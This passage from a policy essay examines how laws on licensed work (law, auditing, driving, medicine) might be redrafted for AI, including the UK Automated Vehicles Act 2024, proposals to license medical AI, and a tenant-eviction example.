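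These laws mostly help after the harm, and only if somebody notices it. Suppose a man writes his will with a program whose instructions leave out the need for witnesses, and nobody notices the mistake until after he dies. His daughter may then struggle to prove what he entered into the program, and the company may have gone out of business. Licensing is supposed to prevent some of these mistakes by testing people before they give advice.

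*Pintarich* also shows that a person can discover the right claim too late. At the appeal hearing, the judges asked whether he wanted to argue contract law or estoppel, which can stop someone from going back on a statement that another person relied on. He tried to add both, but the judges refused because he hadn't raised them at trial, where the tax office might have offered different evidence in response.

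### When coverage means a ban

The opposite worry is that reserving work for humans blocks useful software. Markovich shares NCSC's concern that the rules on unauthorized practice of law discourage companies from building tools for people who can't afford lawyers.

Licensing rules create this problem because a program can't get a license. If a court holds that a company's software does work reserved for lawyers, the company has to withdraw the software or add a lawyer, however accurate and safe the software is. If the court holds that the software is outside the definition, the company needs no license and faces no professional standards, even if the software is unsafe.

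The same definition can be too strict for a program that makes fewer mistakes than lawyers and too lax for one that makes more. The ban does more harm as the best programs improve, because more people lose access to good advice.

Companies don't face this choice under the tax ruling or the home valuation rule because they can meet the requirements and still use the software. This matters in home lending, where some commenters on the valuation rule said banks were already short of appraisers.

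The majority's test in *Pintarich* could create a similar barrier in government. Kerr noted that several Australian departments already use automated systems to make bulk decisions. If one of these systems approves a family's benefit and no official looks at the case, no one has gone through the mental process the test requires. The family may then have no valid decision to rely on, unless a statute lets the program decide.

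### Is accountability a reason to keep human judgment?

The best case for keeping human judgment is the argument for the auditor's duty, that a person should be responsible for the judgment even if a machine could judge better. The same argument applies to other licensed work, because clients and courts can ask a lawyer or an engineer for her reasons, and a licensing board can punish her for carelessness.

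The strongest answer is that someone can be accountable without having exercised judgment. The IRS treated the software company as a preparer even though nobody there had looked at the customer's return. Legislatures can also require companies to carry insurance and pay for their programs' mistakes, and a company can often pay more than an individual.

Requiring human judgment can even weaken accountability. The Australian tax office was not bound by its own letter because its officer had not considered the interest. A doctor who must approve hundreds of a program's decisions a day may take the blame for errors she had no real chance to catch, while the program's maker avoids it.

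This answer is convincing when the main concern is compensation. A customer whose software miscalculated his taxes mostly needs someone who can pay, and it matters little whether anyone thought about his return.

This argument is less convincing when the public relies on somebody to refuse, as investors rely on auditors to reject misleading accounts. An auditor who approves such accounts could lose her license, but a company that sells audit software to managers has a reason to keep them happy and may treat an occasional fine as a cost of doing business. Legislatures could raise the fines, but regulators can only punish wrongdoing they know about, and they may depend on the auditor to discover it.

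## What wording can replace human judgment in a legal definition?

Legislatures can hold a software company accountable without mentioning judgment. Drafters can choose from several substitutes, and an eviction case shows how they differ.

Suppose a landlord sues a tenant over two months' unpaid rent and asks the court to evict her. Her heating has been broken since November. She can't afford a lawyer, so she describes the problem to an AI program. It tells her the broken heating may be a defense, advises her to raise it, and fills in the form she must file with the court. If the program gets the deadline wrong, she could lose her home without a hearing.

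### Acts, decisions and labels

A legislature could define law practice as advising someone on her legal rights or preparing her court papers, whoever or whatever does it. That would cover the program even after it improved. New York's chatbot bill gets a similar result by treating the advice as if a human had given it. But a program can't get a law license, so the tenant would lose the program's help unless a second provision let providers of good programs qualify.

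The legislature could instead reserve one decision for humans, such as which defenses a tenant should raise, and let the program collect the facts and fill in the rest of the form. California's similar rule on denials of health insurance is workable because insurers can employ physicians to make the decision. This tenant has no lawyer, so she would have to make the hardest choice alone. Reserving decisions for humans makes more sense when an institution has power over someone. A law allowing only human judges to order evictions would protect her, provided the judge actually considered the case.

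Rules about labels would let the company keep selling the program. If the law protected only the title of lawyer, the company could sell the program under any other name. Under an exemption like the one in Texas, it could sell the program if it stated that the program is no substitute for a lawyer. Both rules treat good and bad programs alike. The warning is useful to people who could hire a lawyer instead, but this tenant can't.

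### How Britain moved responsibility away from the driver

The most complete redraft so far is in traffic law, which traditionally relies on a human driver whom the state can prosecute. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* divides that driver's responsibilities among a company, the person in the driver's seat and, on journeys that need nobody in that seat, a licensed operator.

A vehicle passes the act's self-driving test if it can travel "safely and legally" without anyone controlling it or watching the road ready to step in. The transport secretary can then authorize it for particular places and conditions. A car that needs someone to watch it fails the test, so its maker can't count on a bored driver to catch the software's mistakes. The test therefore avoids much of the problem of nominal judgment.

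Each authorized vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which could be its manufacturer. The entity must have a good reputation and sound finances, and it is responsible for making sure the vehicle keeps passing the test.

Suppose a woman turns on an authorized feature on a motorway, and the car drives at 70 miles an hour through roadworks where the limit is 50. She is in a position to take control but isn't controlling the car, which makes her the "user-in-charge". She doesn't commit a speeding offense. The government can order the company to prevent similar violations, make amends to people who suffered from this one, or pay a penalty. It can also suspend the authorization.

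She keeps the driver's other duties. Her immunity covers the way the car drives but not her own condition, so she still can't be drunk. The car may signal that she must take over within a set time. If she doesn't, she generally loses her immunity when the time runs out, although the car must still safely handle her failure to respond.

If a vehicle can travel with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator has to detect and respond to problems on the journey. Using a vehicle with neither a driver nor this oversight becomes a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if it kills someone. Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* adds that, under a 2018 act, crash victims seeking compensation don't have to prove fault.

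To decide whether a self-driving car has committed a traffic infraction, officials ask whether its behavior would have been an offense if a person had been in control. They must assume that nothing can be proved about that imaginary person's state of mind. Speeding still counts because it requires no proof of intent. Officials therefore don't have to look for a mental process in the software, the way the majority in *Pintarich* looked for one in the tax officer.

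### Why the benchmark is still a human driver

Under the act, the government must write safety principles aimed at making authorized vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and making British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The law still refers to human ability, but only as a standard for how well the car drives. Better software meets that standard more easily but is still regulated.

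The Law Commissions, official bodies that recommend legal reforms, had considered three safety standards for automated vehicles. A vehicle would have to be as safe as a careful and competent driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through her own fault, or safer than the average driver. Everyone they consulted wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but people disagreed about how much safer.

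The UK government's consultation document *Automated vehicles* (June 2026) proposes the careful and competent driver as the minimum standard for self-driving vehicles. This is stricter than an average-driver standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. A draft international regulation uses nearly the same words, and nobody has defined a higher standard that regulators could measure. The government also expects a higher standard to delay vehicles that could already prevent injuries.

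Some respondents thought the standard was too low for machines that never get tired. The consultation document cites research by the American robotaxi company Waymo that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million driverless miles. In a newer analysis of more than 270 million miles through June 2026, Waymo found 82% fewer injury crashes, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). If the best vehicles are that safe, a benchmark based on human drivers could allow others that are several times as dangerous. The government can raise the standard without a new act, because a revision takes effect after 40 days unless either house of Parliament objects.

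Ministers decided against a numerical target, partly because early pilots will be too small to test one. Suppose the target were at most one serious injury per 10 million miles. Even if nobody was hurt, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles before regulators could be 95% confident that it met the target. A hundred cars each driving 100 miles a day would take about eight years to cover that distance.

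The ten draft principles mostly describe behavior instead, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic law and responding to the emergency services. Examiners can test behavior before launch. A car that passes every test can still crash in a situation nobody tried, so the act also requires the government to monitor authorized vehicles and report each year.

### How much of the act is in force?

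By June 2026, neither the authorization scheme nor the rules on users-in-charge had come into force. Jones Day's *Driverless vehicles on British roads operating under the self-driving pilot scheme* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date for the full act. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), Lightwood, the minister responsible, said the principles would go to Parliament in 2027. The government can't authorize any vehicle until the principles take effect.

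Part 5 of the act, which lets the government issue permits for automated passenger services, took effect early, on May 15, 2026. The section on civil sanctions for breaking the permit rules did not take effect then, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* (2026). Permits can last up to five years, but the first will run for about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations* (2026).

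Uber and the British company Wayve began selling self-driving rides in London on September 3 without using the new permits. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that London's transport authority licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles. A licensed driver must therefore sit at the wheel and stay legally responsible, even while the software drives. At that point, no operator had completed the first stage of the permit process in London.

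In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) noted that no fully driverless passenger service had launched in Europe. The committee was not convinced that safety results from American cities would hold on London's roads. The act's division of responsibility is carefully worked out, but nobody has yet seen how it works after a serious crash.

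### Licensing the AI itself

A legislature could also license the AI itself, as *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) proposes for generative AI in medicine. The FDA's device rules work best for a narrow tool from a single manufacturer, but a medical chatbot can do many tasks and may combine one company's model with another's fine-tuning and a third's add-ons.

Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, summarizes how the license would work:

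| Stage | What would happen |
|---|---|
| Examination | The AI takes an equivalent of the national board exams for each skill it will use |
| Supervised practice | Accredited health systems run a supervised pilot, the AI's "residency" |
| Scope | The license lists the AI's functions, its patients and how independently it may act |
| Renewal | Each year the AI repeats updated tests, and a board reviews its clinical results |
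| Discipline | The board can require fixes, put the AI on probation, or suspend or revoke the license |

Under the proposal, a new federal board would ideally run this system, though the FDA and state medical boards could share the work. Supervising doctors and their institutions would be liable for riskier functions, and developers would be liable for less risky ones where the AI acted more independently.

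Losing a license can't deter a program, so the discipline works only if it hurts a company. According to CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*, the developer would get a license for the base model. But if the base model is sound and another company's fine-tuning makes it recommend dangerous doses, suspending the base model's license would punish the wrong developer. In their editorial *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) ask who is responsible, call the proposal a "clever thought experiment" and doubt that regulators would easily find the expertise it needs.

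Passing an exam is weaker evidence of competence for an AI model than for a person. Someone who can answer hard questions about kidney disease can usually be trusted with the easy ones, but a model may pass the exam and then make a mistake no doctor would make. The model may also have seen similar questions in training. Supervised practice is better evidence because it tests the model on real patients.

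Penn LDI reports that Bergman, Emanuel and Wachter endorse the idea, particularly for AI that plans and acts without supervision. But supporters don't necessarily want AI to gain independence quickly. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) calls the state's prescribing pilot a "flawed regulatory playbook".

The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) also borrows the idea of supervised practice, but it would require a supermajority vote for any rule that restricts what medical AI may do. The institute reasonably worries that doctors will use such rules to protect their own work, but the supermajority requirement would also make it harder to respond to a real danger.

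### What does a license mean if the model keeps changing?

Medical licensing rests on the assumption that a doctor who passes the exam in January will be much the same in December. An AI's developer, however, may replace its model several times in that period. If an AI passed an annual test in January and its model was replaced in April, July and October, patients would be left with three versions that had never taken the test.

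Testing every new version on the exam would be fairly easy, because software can answer thousands of questions overnight, but supervised practice can't speed up in the same way. If the residency took six months, each version would be out of date before completing it.

The board could license one version and forbid changes, but then patients would be stuck with mistakes the developer already knew how to fix. It could allow minor updates without a new test, but it is hard to know which updates are minor. A change meant to shorten the AI's answers might also remove a drug warning.

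A better solution is to make the developer responsible for testing each update on the same cases as the old version and releasing it to a few clinics first. The board would inspect the developer's testing and require a new residency only when the AI took on new functions. This is similar to the British approach to cars, in which a company must keep a vehicle up to standard after it is authorized. The license would in effect belong to the company.

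### The tenant under each option

If the state licensed the tenant's program, it might first test the program on housing law. Lawyers at a legal aid clinic could then check the program's first few hundred court forms. The license might cover only evictions for unpaid rent, and the program would need new tests whenever the state changed its eviction law.

If the state authorized the company instead, the company would have to show that it had competent staff, insurance and a way to find and correct mistakes, much as Garfield.Law did in England. The cost might keep out a small nonprofit.

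A performance standard might require the program to give the right filing deadline in 999 of 1,000 test cases and to spot defenses as often as a careful housing lawyer. This would directly measure what matters to the tenant, but somebody would still have to be responsible for the program's failures.

| Wording | Does it cover machine work? | Does it allow safe automation? | Does it name someone accountable? | Will it survive better models? |
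|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define the act, whoever or whatever performs it | Yes | No, unless providers can qualify | Only if it names the provider | Yes, but a ban does more harm as programs improve |
| Reserve named decisions for humans | Only for those decisions | For the rest of the work | Yes, the person who decides | Partly; people may stop really deciding |
| Authorize the firm or operator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
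| Protect titles only | No | Yes, and unsafe automation too | Only for false titles | Yes, but it never covered the work |
| Exempt software that carries a disclaimer | No | Yes, and unsafe automation too | No | Yes, but the software stays exempt even if it is bad |
| License the AI system | Yes | Yes | Only if a company answers for it | Only if it deals with updates |
| Set performance standards | Yes | Yes | Not without another rule | Yes, if regulators can raise them |

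Authorizing the firm does best on these tests, but it doesn't settle how good the program must be. The British act therefore combines authorization with a performance standard and defines infractions by what the car did. A housing law could do the same by requiring anyone who offers automated eviction advice or court forms to get authorization, answer for the results and meet a set standard.

The program's mistakes would be harder to notice than a car crash, because a tenant who loses her case may never learn that the program overlooked a defense. The regulator would have to check random samples of finished cases, as with insurance denials.

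It would also be harder to choose the benchmark. The usual alternative to a self-driving car is a human driver, but this tenant's alternative is no lawyer. A program that spots fewer defenses than a good housing lawyer could save many people's homes, and a standard set at the lawyer's level would prevent those people from using it. The British act's other aim, that roads should be safer than they would otherwise be, is easier to adapt. The program would have to leave tenants better off than they would be without it. That standard would be too low for tenants who already have a lawyer, because they might give up good advice for worse.
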